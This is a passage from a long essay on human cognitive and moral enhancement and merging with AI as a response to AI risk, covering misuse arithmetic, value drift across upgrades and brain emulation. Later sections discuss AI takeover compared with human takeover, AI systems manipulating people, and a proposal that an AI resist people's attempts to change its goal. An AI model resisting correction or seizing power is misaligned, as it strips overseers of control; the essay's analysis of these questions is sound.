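Between the first row and the second, access rises a thousandfold and the chance goes from about one in 12,500 to about one in 13, although people are no more malevolent. To cancel that rise, moral enhancement would have to cut the number of people who want a catastrophe a thousandfold, from 80 to fewer than one. A voluntary programme would probably miss the people who matter most, because someone who wants to kill millions has no reason to sign up. This is why Persson and Savulescu favour compulsion. The treatment would also have to be very effective. Harris points out that moral enhancement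 would at best reduce malevolence, while on Persson and Savulescu's own account a very few malevolent people are enough to cause a catastrophe.

Small yearly risks add up by the same arithmetic, with years in place of people. A yearly risk of 0.1% comes to about 10% over a century, and a yearly risk of 1% to about 63%. These totals hold only if the risk stays constant. If it started at 1% a year and halved every decade, the total for the century would be about 18%.

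The table also depends on the assumption that will and ability are unrelated, which may be wrong. Learning to make a biological weapon takes years of study and usually the help of colleagues, and many people with murderous aims lack the patience, the training or the trust of others. If people who want a catastrophe were a tenth as likely as average to be able to cause one, the average in the second row would fall from 0.08 to 0.008. Determined groups can get round this obstacle by recruiting. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo attracted trained scientists and released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people, though it might have killed thousands. A merger could remove the obstacle if the AI system supplied the knowledge and patience that the person lacked, or add a new one if the system refused to help.

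Defences can improve as well. If defenders now stop nine attempts in ten, they would have to stop all but one in 10,000 to offset a thousandfold rise in attempts. That would be hard, but defences sometimes improve quickly. In 2011 Persson and Savulescu used Ebola as an example of a virus that would be hard to block, because the vaccine then available had worked only in monkeys and only within 30 minutes of exposure. In 2019, a few years after the West African epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, European and American regulators approved an Ebola vaccine that people can take in advance.

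A catastrophe that kills many people is also much more likely than one that kills everyone. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that a disaster would have to reach nearly everyone, in every environment where humans live, to cause extinction, and people would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it. Smarter people might be better at responding. The misuse calculation omits this because it includes only how ability helps attackers.

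### Mistakes and apathy

Harris complains that Persson and Savulescu write almost as if only wicked people were dangerous. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have global village idiots and that just one could be too many. Moral enhancement would do little to stop an honest person from misjudging a risk, while cognitive enhancement might make such mistakes rarer.

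Persson and Savulescu first replied that they had never called wickedness the only danger, and that moral enhancement could be necessary without being sufficient. They have since moved further in Harris's direction. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), they granted that people rarely if ever harm others for its own sake. They now stress harm that people cause by mistake, or while pursuing smaller benefits for themselves and those close to them. Because a complex system can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right, an unintended effect is more likely to be bad than good. They conclude that people need moral enhancement to become less partial, and perhaps cognitive enhancement to better predict the results of their actions.

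Miscalculation is a more plausible explanation for most human harm, but it weakens the case against making people smarter first, because better calculation is an obvious remedy. Whether it would be enough depends on how fast people's powers grew compared with their foresight. If people could predict the effects of their actions twice as far ahead, but those effects reached ten times as far, they would fail to foresee more of them than before.

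Apathy can also lead to disaster. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) separates means of deliberate destruction, such as nuclear weapons, from threats like climate change and antibiotic resistance, which grow because people do not care enough to change their behavior. Moral enhancement would not have to reach everyone to reduce the second kind of threat. If half the population became more willing to make sacrifices for strangers, emissions might fall a good deal. But treating half the population at random would still leave about 40 of the 80 people who want a catastrophe untreated.

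### Moral enhancement needs science too

In *The perils of failing to enhance*, the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton argues that holding back cognitive enhancement because of its dangers could also delay moral enhancement. Nobody can yet make people more just or altruistic by biological means, and finding out how will take a lot of science. Cognitively enhanced researchers might do that science faster.

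Fenton also thinks that Persson and Savulescu weighed the risks badly. They compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a little, and said it would be almost crazy to enter. Fenton objects that the possible gain could be very large for people who live with disease, disability or failing crops, and is small only for those whose lives already go well. She adds that refusing to enhance people could also end in catastrophe, for instance if nobody were clever enough to solve climate change in time.

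Persson and Savulescu replied that even a very slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. This would decide the question if only enhancement carried such a risk. If forgoing enhancement carries one too, both risks deserve special weight, and people still have to compare their probabilities.

Persson and Savulescu also deny that they wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They say they called scientific progress worse in one respect, not worse overall. They ask why people can't pursue both kinds of enhancement and use some of the faster research to improve morals. Harris read too much into their 2008 paper, which gave a reason not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future but also gave reasons in favour. It did not settle which were stronger, so readers can't use it to decide whether to fund a memory implant, for example.

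In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese accept the danger of misuse, but also consider the harm of delaying cognitive progress and moral enhancement. They propose to start by giving cognitive enhancements, under regulation, only to researchers who are trying to develop safe and effective moral enhancement. Once those researchers had succeeded, other people could have cognitive enhancement too, but only if they accepted moral enhancement first.

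Restricting access to a small group reduces the risk of misuse. If one person in 100 million is a would-be destroyer, a group of 10,000 researchers would include an average of 0.0001. But the proposal doesn't protect against an able researcher's mistake, and nobody knows how long the wait for a moral enhancement would be. Meanwhile, companies would have a product that customers wanted, and countries that allowed its sale would gain an advantage over those that didn't. Like the proposal to give implants to AI alignment researchers first, this one rules out giving everyone early access and relies on a favoured group to share its lead.

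### Does intelligence improve conduct?

Greater intelligence might solve the problem by itself if it made people behave better, and Harris thinks it largely would. He argues that racial prejudice usually rests on false beliefs or careless generalising from a few cases, and that education, public disapproval and law have greatly reduced it in a century. Persson and Savulescu agree that learning helps, but suspect that xenophobia often persists in people who seem tolerant and can resurface when resources run short, as in Rwanda in the 1990s. They add that cognitive enhancement does little for someone who already knows what is right but doesn't do it.

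In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon say they think that nobody can coherently aim at either cognitive or moral enhancement without aiming partly at the other. They define an enhancement by the kind of flourishing it aims at, and argue that a flourishing mind needs wisdom as well as facts. One of their examples is Derek, who knows more than most people but whose mind is hardly flourishing, because he memorises sports statistics until his relationships suffer and he can no longer make sensible everyday decisions. Since wisdom includes knowing how to live well, they conclude that real cognitive enhancement would bring some moral improvement and so be less risky than Persson and Savulescu suppose.

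This may be a good account of what people should want from enhancement, but it doesn't reduce the risk from devices that fall short of it. Engineers can measure memory and speed much more easily than wisdom, and they will probably build what they can measure. An implant that made Derek better at statistics would not count as a full cognitive enhancement under this definition, but it could make him better at designing a weapon.

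Experiments give Harris some support. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave volunteers a reasoning test based on visual patterns and sorted them into higher- and lower-scoring groups. Within each group, pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. After every round there was a 75% chance of another. Cooperation began at similar levels in both kinds of group, then rose to almost 100% in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the lower-scoring ones. When the researchers sorted people by agreeableness or conscientiousness instead, the effects on cooperation soon faded.

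Intelligence seems to have mattered more than good nature in these results, and a further condition suggests why. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, so pairings lasted only two rounds on average, the difference between the higher- and lower-scoring groups disappeared. The cleverer players apparently cooperated because they saw that they would benefit. People who think ahead in this way are easier to live with as long as they need one another. A merged person who could get what they wanted without anyone's cooperation might conclude, just as correctly, that they would gain more by cheating.

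People can also use their intelligence to serve their loyalties. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results. Some saw a trial of a skin cream in which 223 users got better and 75 got worse, while among non-users 107 got better and 21 got worse. A larger share of users than non-users got worse (25% against 16%), but many readers notice the large number of users who improved and conclude that the cream works. Others saw the same figures presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime in different cities. The researchers also swapped the labels so that the correct answer sometimes supported the ban and sometimes opposed it.

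People with better number skills were more often right about the skin cream. On the gun ban, people were more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics, by 25 percentage points among those with weak number skills and 45 points among those with strong skills. Kahan and colleagues think skilled people look past the obvious reading of the data mainly when they dislike it.

Later research makes that pattern less certain. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, found no sign that people with stronger numerical skills were more biased. So intelligence may not make partisanship worse, but the study offers little evidence that it cures it.

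### Freedom to fall

Harris takes a further objection from John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris reads this to mean that good conduct has value only if the person could have chosen otherwise. A treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would therefore abolish virtue along with vice, and Harris would not wish to give up freedom even to survive.

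Persson and Savulescu answer by considering two views of freedom. If people can be free even when prior causes fully determine their choices, a treatment that more often led them to do what they think right would leave them as free as a naturally virtuous person, who also finds some acts unthinkable. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines a choice, no treatment could be fully effective, because people's freedom would limit its effect.

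Both halves of the dilemma are open to doubt. Even if causes determine everyone's choices, the kind of cause may still matter. A hypnotised person and a person who has thought something over may both act from causes, but most people would call only the second one free. And if freedom depends on choices being undetermined, a drug or implant might reduce the indeterminacy rather than be limited by it. Persson and Savulescu (2016) give a better reply in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* when they consider the victims. They imagine a God Machine, a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks any decision to commit an atrocity. They argue that people would keep extensive freedom under such a machine, and that sparing the victims would justify the loss of the rest. Societies already lock up murderers for a similar reason.

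The God Machine would be less far-fetched for people who had merged with machines, because an AI system that helped form their decisions might be able to block some of them. A narrow rule against mass murder wouldn't stop most people from doing anything they valued, but the same mechanism could enforce any other rule.

### Who would judge?

Stronger moral motivation makes a person try harder to do what they already think is right. An inquisitor who believes it is right to burn heretics, for example, would burn more of them if he had a stronger sense of duty. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, therefore distinguishes a treatment that makes people more motivated to be moral from one that ensures their morality improves. Persson and Savulescu accept that moral reasoning has to guide moral motivation, and that philosophers still disagree about whether justice means giving people what they deserve,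 what they have a right to, or equal shares.

One way around the disagreement is to look for a minimal definition of moral enhancement that nearly everyone accepts. *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* (2017) counts a treatment as a moral enhancement if it makes someone more likely to consider another person's welfare in some situation, and no less likely to do so in any other situation or towards anyone else. But a drug that made people care more about their own families, and no less about strangers, would count. Persson and Savulescu would object, because they think favouring one's own is a large part of the danger.

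In 2014 Alexander Andersson, then a philosophy student at Gothenburg, argued in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable* that if people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu say, the deficiency will affect any moral enhancement policies they design and any institution that carries them out. A commenter replied that the same reasoning would rule out moral education, since the parents and teachers who bring up children are also flawed. On this reading, people usually judge well but sometimes fail catastrophically, and they could use their ordinary good judgement to guard against the failures. Andersson answered that a person can always stop listening to a lecture.

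Employers and governments would have their own ideas about which morals to improve. Another commenter on Andersson's post suggested that people might take up moral enhancement voluntarily, because employers would prefer enhanced police officers, doctors and teachers. A third replied that a company might want loyalty rather than goodness, and a government might want the right ideology. The philosopher Robert Sparrow warns in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* that moral enhancement could revive dangerous ideas about people being naturally unequal in their moral faculties. People with official proof of their better morals might well think they were entitled to rule everyone else.

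A programme that aimed only to remove the wish to kill millions would avoid most of these disputes, because hardly anyone defends that wish. But to reach 80 unknown people, it would have to screen or treat eight billion, and whoever ran it would gain a way to change what everyone wants. In *Better living through chemistry*, Sparrow argues that people are much more likely to misuse any technology that shapes dispositions than to use it for good. Someone misusing a drug would have to get others to take it, but a software update might be enough to change the dispositions of people who have implants that write to the brain.

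## Would a person's values survive a large upgrade?

A kind and careful person could still become dangerous if an upgrade changed what they cared about, or gave them choices on which their values had never been tested. Yudkowsky, who later backed human enhancement as a response to AI, described the first worry in a 2009 essay. He was a transhumanist who thought greater intelligence was a good goal, but he wanted other transhumanists to stop talking about becoming a hundred times smarter as if the brain had a dial to turn up.

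### Parts that fit one another

Natural selection tested each part of the brain over thousands of generations, but always alongside the other parts as they were at the time. Testing makes a system robust under the conditions tested, and sometimes under slightly different ones. A part that has worked well so far may therefore work badly once a neighbouring part grows larger or more active.

Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, in which a person lacks a small piece of chromosome 7. Children with the syndrome don't show the normal fear of adults they don't know. Most of their mental abilities are weak, and some never learn basic arithmetic, yet they often talk early and fluently. Yudkowsky took his explanation from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. The back of the cortex is smaller than usual in these people while the frontal lobes are about normal, so signals from the frontal lobes,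 including some social emotions, may have more influence than signals from elsewhere in the brain. If Deacon is right, a change in the brain's proportions was enough to alter how a person feels about strangers, although no part of the brain had grown. Readers of the essay questioned the details. One suggested that people with the syndrome might talk well because talking is the one skill they can practise, but that would not explain the missing fear.

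He also points to psychosis. A slight imbalance in the brain's chemical signals, or a lack of sleep, can leave an ordinary student convinced that everyone around him is part of a conspiracy.

An upgrade would probably involve many changes. If the first one works, the second acts on a brain already outside its tested range, and each further change uses up more of whatever tolerance remains. Some kinds of madness might take a long time to appear, so a trial period after each step could miss them. A person might also never notice their goals shifting if the shift was slight each time, as the balance among their emotions changed.

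Yudkowsky had been much bolder as a teenager. In *Algernon's Law* (1996), he proposed using wires in the brain to stimulate particular emotions continuously, hoping the brain would devote more neurons to the abilities those emotions call on. He guessed that frustration prompts people to combine things in new ways, so under his plan engineers could have made someone more inventive by keeping them permanently frustrated. He thought nobody could predict the side effects, and he accepted that the person would have blind spots. The theory was speculation, but it shows how closely ability and motive might be connected.

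### Why improvement may still be possible

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, see some truth in the idea that the brain is too finely balanced to improve. They note that medical care, which is mostly meant only to restore people to health, causes an estimated 2 to 4% of deaths in the United States. Starting from the same worry as Algernon's law, they suggest that anyone who proposes an enhancement should first ask why humans have not already evolved to be that way. They describe three kinds of good answer, which make an enhancement more promising.

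Conditions have changed since the human brain evolved. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. Food is no longer scarce in rich countries, and surgeons can deliver a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal. A treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy might therefore be a benefit today, although it would have been a handicap on the savannah.

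People want things that natural selection does not favour. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined a gene variant that made someone a genius who wanted only one child. Such a variant would tend to die out, but the person who had it might be delighted with it.

The remaining answer is that engineers have tools and materials that evolution lacked. This is clearly true of brain implants, since no mutation could have produced a silicon chip.

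These answers explain why people lack an improvement now, but they don't show that the rest of the brain would keep working as before if it were added. Bostrom and Sandberg make a similar point about modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake. Sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands its other functions, so plentiful food is not a good enough reason to think that people can safely sleep less. A chip is a more extreme case. Its absence from nature is no evidence against it, but brains containing one have never been through natural selection. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, still warn that attempts to enhance complex evolved systems often fail or backfire.

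The heuristic also measures success by what people value. That is reasonable when someone is choosing an improvement, but the heuristic gives no guidance if the improvement would change those values.

### Robustness and ordinary growth

Yudkowsky's readers replied more directly, with arguments from biology. They pointed out that living things keep working through many disturbances, and that people with severe brain damage sometimes learn to compensate. One commenter proposed enlarging the frontal cortex slightly, giving the brain a few years to adapt, and then enlarging it again. Another suggested speeding up every part of the brain by the same factor, which would keep them in proportion. But the outside world would not speed up, so a brain that learns to connect events a certain time apart might connect the wrong ones.

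A robust brain could also adapt smoothly to a new part while the person came to want different things. One commenter wrote that an antidepressant had greatly improved their energy and mood but had also made them prone to pointless arguments. They doubted that a less introspective person would have noticed. This is one person's impression, but it describes a change in character that came with a real improvement and was easy to miss.

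Another reply is that people's goals change all the time without any upgrade. Most adults no longer want what they wanted at fifteen, and they are usually glad of the change because their old goals look worse to them now. An upgraded person would presumably be glad too.

But being glad afterwards proves little. Someone who had destroyed their own intelligence would not regret it, and someone who had removed their own empathy might feel fine, though hardly anyone would choose either beforehand. One commenter answered that ordinary growth turns few people into sadists, and almost none of those few have enormous power. Ordinary growth also usually happens for reasons that other people can examine. Someone who gives up a prejudice can often say whom they met or what they read, and a friend can judge whether the reason was good. Someone whose implant had altered their emotional balance might have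 no reason to give, or might invent one.

### Values outside their range

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, argued in 2018 that a person's values might fail even if an upgrade left them unchanged. He compares human values to machine-learning systems, which often go wrong on inputs unlike those in their training. An image classifier that labels ordinary photographs correctly may mislabel one after a tiny change designed to mislead it. Wei Dai suspects that people, too, behave sensibly only within a small and poorly understood range of situations, and would behave badly in many situations outside it.

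Even an AI system trying its best to serve its user could push them out of that range. It could give them power faster than their moral understanding grew, or pleasures much harder to resist than today's video games. It could produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely convincing. If it searched through millions of possibilities for whatever its user wanted most, it might find the ones that made the user's wants malfunction.

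Wei Dai says moral and philosophical reflection helps keep people safe. A commenter called cousin_it trusts instinct more. A person may reason that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, but a gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong stops them.

Wei Dai replied that gut feelings also come from a narrow range of experience. He asked cousin_it to imagine playing a game on a very powerful computer and discovering that it had accidentally evolved creatures that seemed sentient. Is it acceptable to shut the game down? Does it matter if the player saves it first, even with no intention of resuming it, or if other copies of the creatures will run forever elsewhere? Does the player owe the creatures happier lives than they would otherwise have had? Refusing to shut anything down is also risky, because the game might use up resources that could do more good elsewhere.

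Another commenter tried to answer with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objects to irreversibly destroying unique knowledge and experience because doing so deprives the rest of society of it. On that view, the player may close a saved game as long as there is a chance of resuming it. Wei Dai tested the principle on a universe with two isolated computers and one creature in each. One creature can blow up the other computer for a small reward. It never had access to what the other creature knew, so it loses nothing, and the principle seems to allow the killing. The commenter replied that the principle was meant for real situations and need not cover every imaginable one. That is a fair defence of a rule of thumb, but a merged person could face situations that we can only imagine now.

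Wei Dai later suggested that instinct and reasoning check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree and may then slow down. The check can fail if both are wrong in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want. It can also fail if one feels so certain that people ignore the other. He gives Nazism and cults as examples of people exploiting such weaknesses in others. An upgrade might also upset the balance between the two. Someone whose reasoning became ten times faster while their instincts stayed the same could produce far more arguments for ignoring those instincts.

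An alignment researcher in the same discussion thought the comparison with machine learning was too pessimistic. Image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to those they learned from, whereas human reasoning has worked well in cities and laboratories, which are very different from the environment it evolved in. This is good evidence that reasoning in general can handle new environments, but people have had centuries to adjust their morals to cities, and they made terrible mistakes on the way. A merged person might have to adjust within months, with the power to make much larger mistakes.

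### Would two good people agree?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, asks whether different people would still want similar things if each became enormously powerful. He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence lacking just one human value, such as the dislike of boredom, might fill the future with a single pleasant experience repeated forever. More generally, two standards that agree in ordinary cases can conflict when someone pushes one to an extreme. For example, a student who studies moderately for an exam usually learns the subject, but one who will do anything for a higher mark may memorise past papers or cheat.

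Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why this should apply to machines and not to people. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition, or a life of perfect simulated experiences, both of which Yudkowsky treats as disasters. He also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to San Francisco-area train lines that share a track for several stations and then head for opposite ends of the map. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who believe in strict moral rules agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong, but with unlimited power they might build completely different worlds. Even two utilitarians could be far apart if one wanted to maximize happiness and the other only wanted to end suffering, since the second might prefer an empty universe.

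People might come to agree if they reflected long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, and greater power would not make those wishes compatible.

Taken to its limit, the argument would mean that a person could trust only their present self, because even a book or a love affair might change their values slightly. Carlsmith does not accept this. He thinks a great many people would use such power far better than a machine with alien goals would, and he warns against judging anyone by what they would do as an all-powerful dictator. People have never had identical values, and they can live together partly because no one is powerful enough to impose theirs on everyone else.

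This suggests that an upgrade could be acceptable without preserving a person's values exactly. Someone whose values had shifted somewhat would be like a neighbour with different values, and people can usually tolerate such a neighbour as long as they can still refuse and resist. One reader of the essay pointed out that if every additional being with different values made life worse, ordinary population growth would be a disaster, yet few people would rather live in a world of 800 million.

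Musk's hope that many merged people would keep one another in check also relies on a balance of power. Carlsmith thinks such a balance is necessary but not enough. If all the powerful agents were indifferent to ordinary people, they could bargain fairly with one another and still treat everyone else badly. At least some of them would have to care about people without power.

### A human ruler or a machine

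When a balance of power fails completely, one agent may end up ruling everyone. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note for Forethought, Davidson (2025) tentatively leans towards preferring that this agent be an AI system, though many people would rather it were human.

Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from selfish acts that nobody sees. Developers, by contrast, can monitor an AI system throughout its training and try to reward only good conduct. Davidson thought the models available in early 2025 were already more patient, honest and selfless than humans. He also expects an AI ruler to be less prone to revenge and sadism than a human one, and less likely to make a catastrophic mistake.

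However, the average person or AI system would not seize power, and the ranking can reverse among those that would. Suppose people's goodness has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI systems average 1, but their standard deviation is 3 because nobody knows how their training will turn out. If every person and AI system below −2 seizes power, the human rulers will average about −2.4 and the AI rulers about −3.6, even though AI systems are better on average.

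Davidson draws a graph of this kind but doubts that a single cut-off is right. Whether an agent seizes power depends more on its respect for law and other people's freedom than on how good its long-term aims are. An AI takeover would therefore show that training had failed to produce that respect, but it would be weaker evidence about the AI's aims. A human takeover would also reflect badly on the person's character, since the people most willing to attempt one are often callous and self-obsessed. Davidson allows that some of them might behave better once they had nothing left to gain by cruelty.

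He raises the main objection to his own view, which is that future AI systems may spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward getting the job done, and only a little on being kind or honest. Several readers went further, arguing that trained systems often pursue goals their developers never intended, and that an AI takeover is more likely than a human tyranny to kill everyone, while a tyranny might one day end. One of them added that most human desires involve other people, so even a tyrant who wants everyone to cower needs other people alive. Another replied that past tyrants needed supporters, but one with AI systems for workers and companions might not need anybody. The objection about extinction seems the strongest, because a surviving population has some chance of recovering.

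A merger could combine the two dangers by giving a vengeful human ruler a machine's competence at getting revenge. As one commenter noted, any human who took over the world would have to do it with AI, and if Musk ruled through Neuralink and Grok, the result might be good, bad or alien.

The people who upgrade first would also not be a random sample. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists ways that human intelligence amplification (HIA) might increase the danger from AI. It mentions that people who choose an upgrade may already have unusual interests or personalities. The method might directly alter what interests them, and knowing that they are enhanced might change how they see themselves. He included some reasons he does not believe, to test his own position. He still expects amplification to reduce the danger overall, and he explains why in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (published as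 tsvibt, 2025), where he also asks for counterarguments.

### How small losses add up

Suppose that each upgrade keeps 99% of a person's remaining original values and that nothing corrects the loss. More than half of the original values are gone by the 69th upgrade, and about 37% (0.99^100) remain after the 100th.

| What happens at each upgrade | Left after 10 | Left after 50 | Left after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
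| The person keeps 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| The person keeps 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| The person keeps 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| The person keeps 99%, then a check restores a tenth of everything lost so far | 94% | 92% | 92% |

Even a weak check makes a large difference. Over 100 upgrades, restoring a tenth of the accumulated loss after each one works about as well as making every upgrade ten times more faithful. It also keeps the total at about 92% however many upgrades follow, while the total in the 99.9% row keeps falling.

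Values do not come in equal units, so these figures are only illustrative. A 1% loss could be a fading taste for jazz or the end of all concern for strangers. Some changes might be improvements, and some might cancel each other out. If each upgrade moved a value one unit up or down at random, after 100 upgrades it would typically be about ten units from where it started, not 100. But an upgrade could also weaken the person's willingness to accept correction, and then the check would stop working.

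### Small steps and outside checks

Upgrading in small, reversible steps is the most obvious safeguard, and it would give the brain time to adapt. But each new version has to be compared with the original person. If a test allowed a 2% change from the previous version, every upgrade in the 99% row would pass, and the person would still lose most of their values.

Before the first upgrade, a person could record how they would act in several hundred situations, and other people could compare their later answers with the originals. This would catch some changes, such as a new indifference to cruelty. But according to Alexander's argument, very different moral systems agree about familiar situations. Strange situations would reveal more, but the original answers about them would be the least reliable.

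Reversibility has a similar weakness. An upgraded person whose values had drifted might not want to go back, so someone else would need the authority to insist on reversing the upgrade. The person would have to grant that authority beforehand, and whoever held it would have to use it before the person became too powerful to stop. How far an upgrade can be reversed depends on the method. Editing a digital mind raises separate problems.

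People might also avoid small steps for a practical reason. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* argues for concentrating on methods that raise intelligence a lot, because the benefits grow faster than intelligence itself and weak methods do not seem much easier to develop. A strong method would still allow small steps if people could apply it gradually. An implant might make that possible, whereas a child born with edited genes would get the whole change at once.

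Outside checks depend on people who can recognise corruption. Wei Dai thinks attackers have an advantage here. An AI system can easily learn to manipulate people, because its owner can measure whether the targets have started to do what the owner wants. Building a defence is harder, since nobody knows exactly how to tell manipulation from a good argument. A person could cut off all outside contact, but that would also stop them learning from others. A panel would face the same difficulty if it had to judge an upgraded person who argued brilliantly that their new values were better.

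The alignment researcher who had defended human reasoning suggested that highly trained supervisors could oversee AI systems and effectively decide whether humanity was ready for a new technology. Wei Dai answered that this would give the supervisors great power, with a high risk of corrupting them too. Outsiders can probably judge an upgraded person's conduct more reliably than their values, because they can establish whether the person lied, broke an agreement or disabled a safeguard without first deciding what is ultimately good.

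### Idealized humans

Wei Dai's own proposal is to leave the final judgement to people who never face situations they are not ready for. He imagines emulations of human brains living with companions in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, where nobody could manipulate them. An AI system would aim at whatever these idealized humans would want after long reflection. Running the emulations for long enough would take too much computing power at first, so the system would begin by learning from real people and stop relying on them once it could work out more directly what the idealized humans would want.

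A critic objected that people who live through a situation may understand it better than people who think about it from a distance. For example, the writer Christopher Hitchens had defended waterboarding but changed his mind after undergoing it. Wei Dai answered that idealized humans could choose to have such an experience when they felt ready. Another commenter worried that the models of these humans might be inaccurate or might stay sane for only an hour or so, and that they would share the weaknesses of real people if anyone took them out of their safe environment.

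A further drawback of the proposal is that nobody could correct a mistake its designers had made in the AI system's ultimate goal or in the emulations. Wei Dai wants the system to resist real people's attempts to change that goal, because they might become corrupt without anyone noticing. The part of the idea that seems most useful for merging is that people should be able to meet new powers and situations at their own pace, which requires no emulations. That is hard to arrange if they are merging in a hurry to keep up with AI.

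### How far to go

Benson-Tilsen would set a limit on intelligence amplification in advance. In comments under *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he says he aims for seven or perhaps eight standard deviations above average, rather than as much as possible. People about six standard deviations above average have existed, and he would be surprised if humans could not go slightly further. At fifteen standard deviations, he expects that many things could go wrong, from problems with the skull and blood supply to brain cancer and conflict between neurons. He admits this is a wild guess, and he says he made up the numbers in the post's table, which includes a column for value drift.

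The limit is sensible because it stays close to people who have lived, and they are evidence that a brain can be that intelligent and still work. They are weaker evidence that a person's values would survive great power, since most of them lived among colleagues, laws and neighbours that could restrain them. Nobody has had a mind that was partly an AI system, so someone who plans to merge with one has no known example to stay close to when deciding where to stop.

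## Digital minds: identity, copying and speed

Brain emulation would at least start from a known example, because it aims to copy a person who has already lived. An accurate copy would begin with that person's memories, habits and morals, but it could then do things no person has done, such as think a thousand times faster or become ten thousand workers. The original's good record would be some reason to trust the copy, but only if the copy was accurate. People who want this power for themselves also need the copy to be them, because otherwise they will have died and someone else will have the power.

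### Scan, model, run

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces the original's behaviour by any means, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation that can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters for safety because a simulation might act like the person in every familiar situation, then act quite differently once it had unusual power.

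Emulating a brain takes three steps. First, researchers scan the brain, which destroys it. They record its activity while it is alive, then preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice under an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Second, researchers build a model by writing equations for the neurons and connections and adjusting them until the model's activity matches the recordings. Third, they run the model, connect it to a real or virtual body, and compare its behaviour with the original's.

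Researchers mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in the 1980s. In 2024, researchers published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The following year, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. The team had also recorded tens of thousands of those neurons while the mouse watched videos. Researchers very rarely have both kinds of data from one animal.

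A whole mouse brain is about 500 times that size and has some 70 million neurons. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that imaging one would cost $200–300 million and having people check the traces would cost another $7–21 billion. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm's connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish.

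Running a large brain model is easier than making it faithful to a real brain. In 2024 a team simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at roughly 1/120 of the brain's speed, but the model was not a copy of anyone's brain. Whole-brain models of the fly reproduce the known activity of some circuits. No method has yet recorded the individual signals of nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole circuits respond. Because neuromodulators affect mood and motivation, an emulation without them might reason well but care about the wrong things.

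Experts disagree about how long the rest will take. The key findings of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) suggest that faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons may be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists worked on the report, thinks a human emulation is probably a few decades away. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, who were less optimistic. The median respondent gave even odds of an emulated worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, and a 10% chance of a human by 2075.

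The survey also asked how likely it was that a perfectly preserved brain would hold enough information for an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median answer was 40%, rising to 62% if researchers had recorded that animal's brain cells beforehand. The median was 41% for the easier question of whether anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents gave an answer near the median. Only 7% of the invited computational neuroscientists and 12% of the invited memory specialists replied. The invitation did not mention emulation, which makes it less likely that emulation enthusiasts were overrepresented.

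These figures are about memory, but safety depends more on character. A copy might remember every promise the original had made yet feel less bound by them. Friends might take years to notice a slightly weaker conscience, though they could notice a missing memory in an afternoon.

### Would the copy be the same person?

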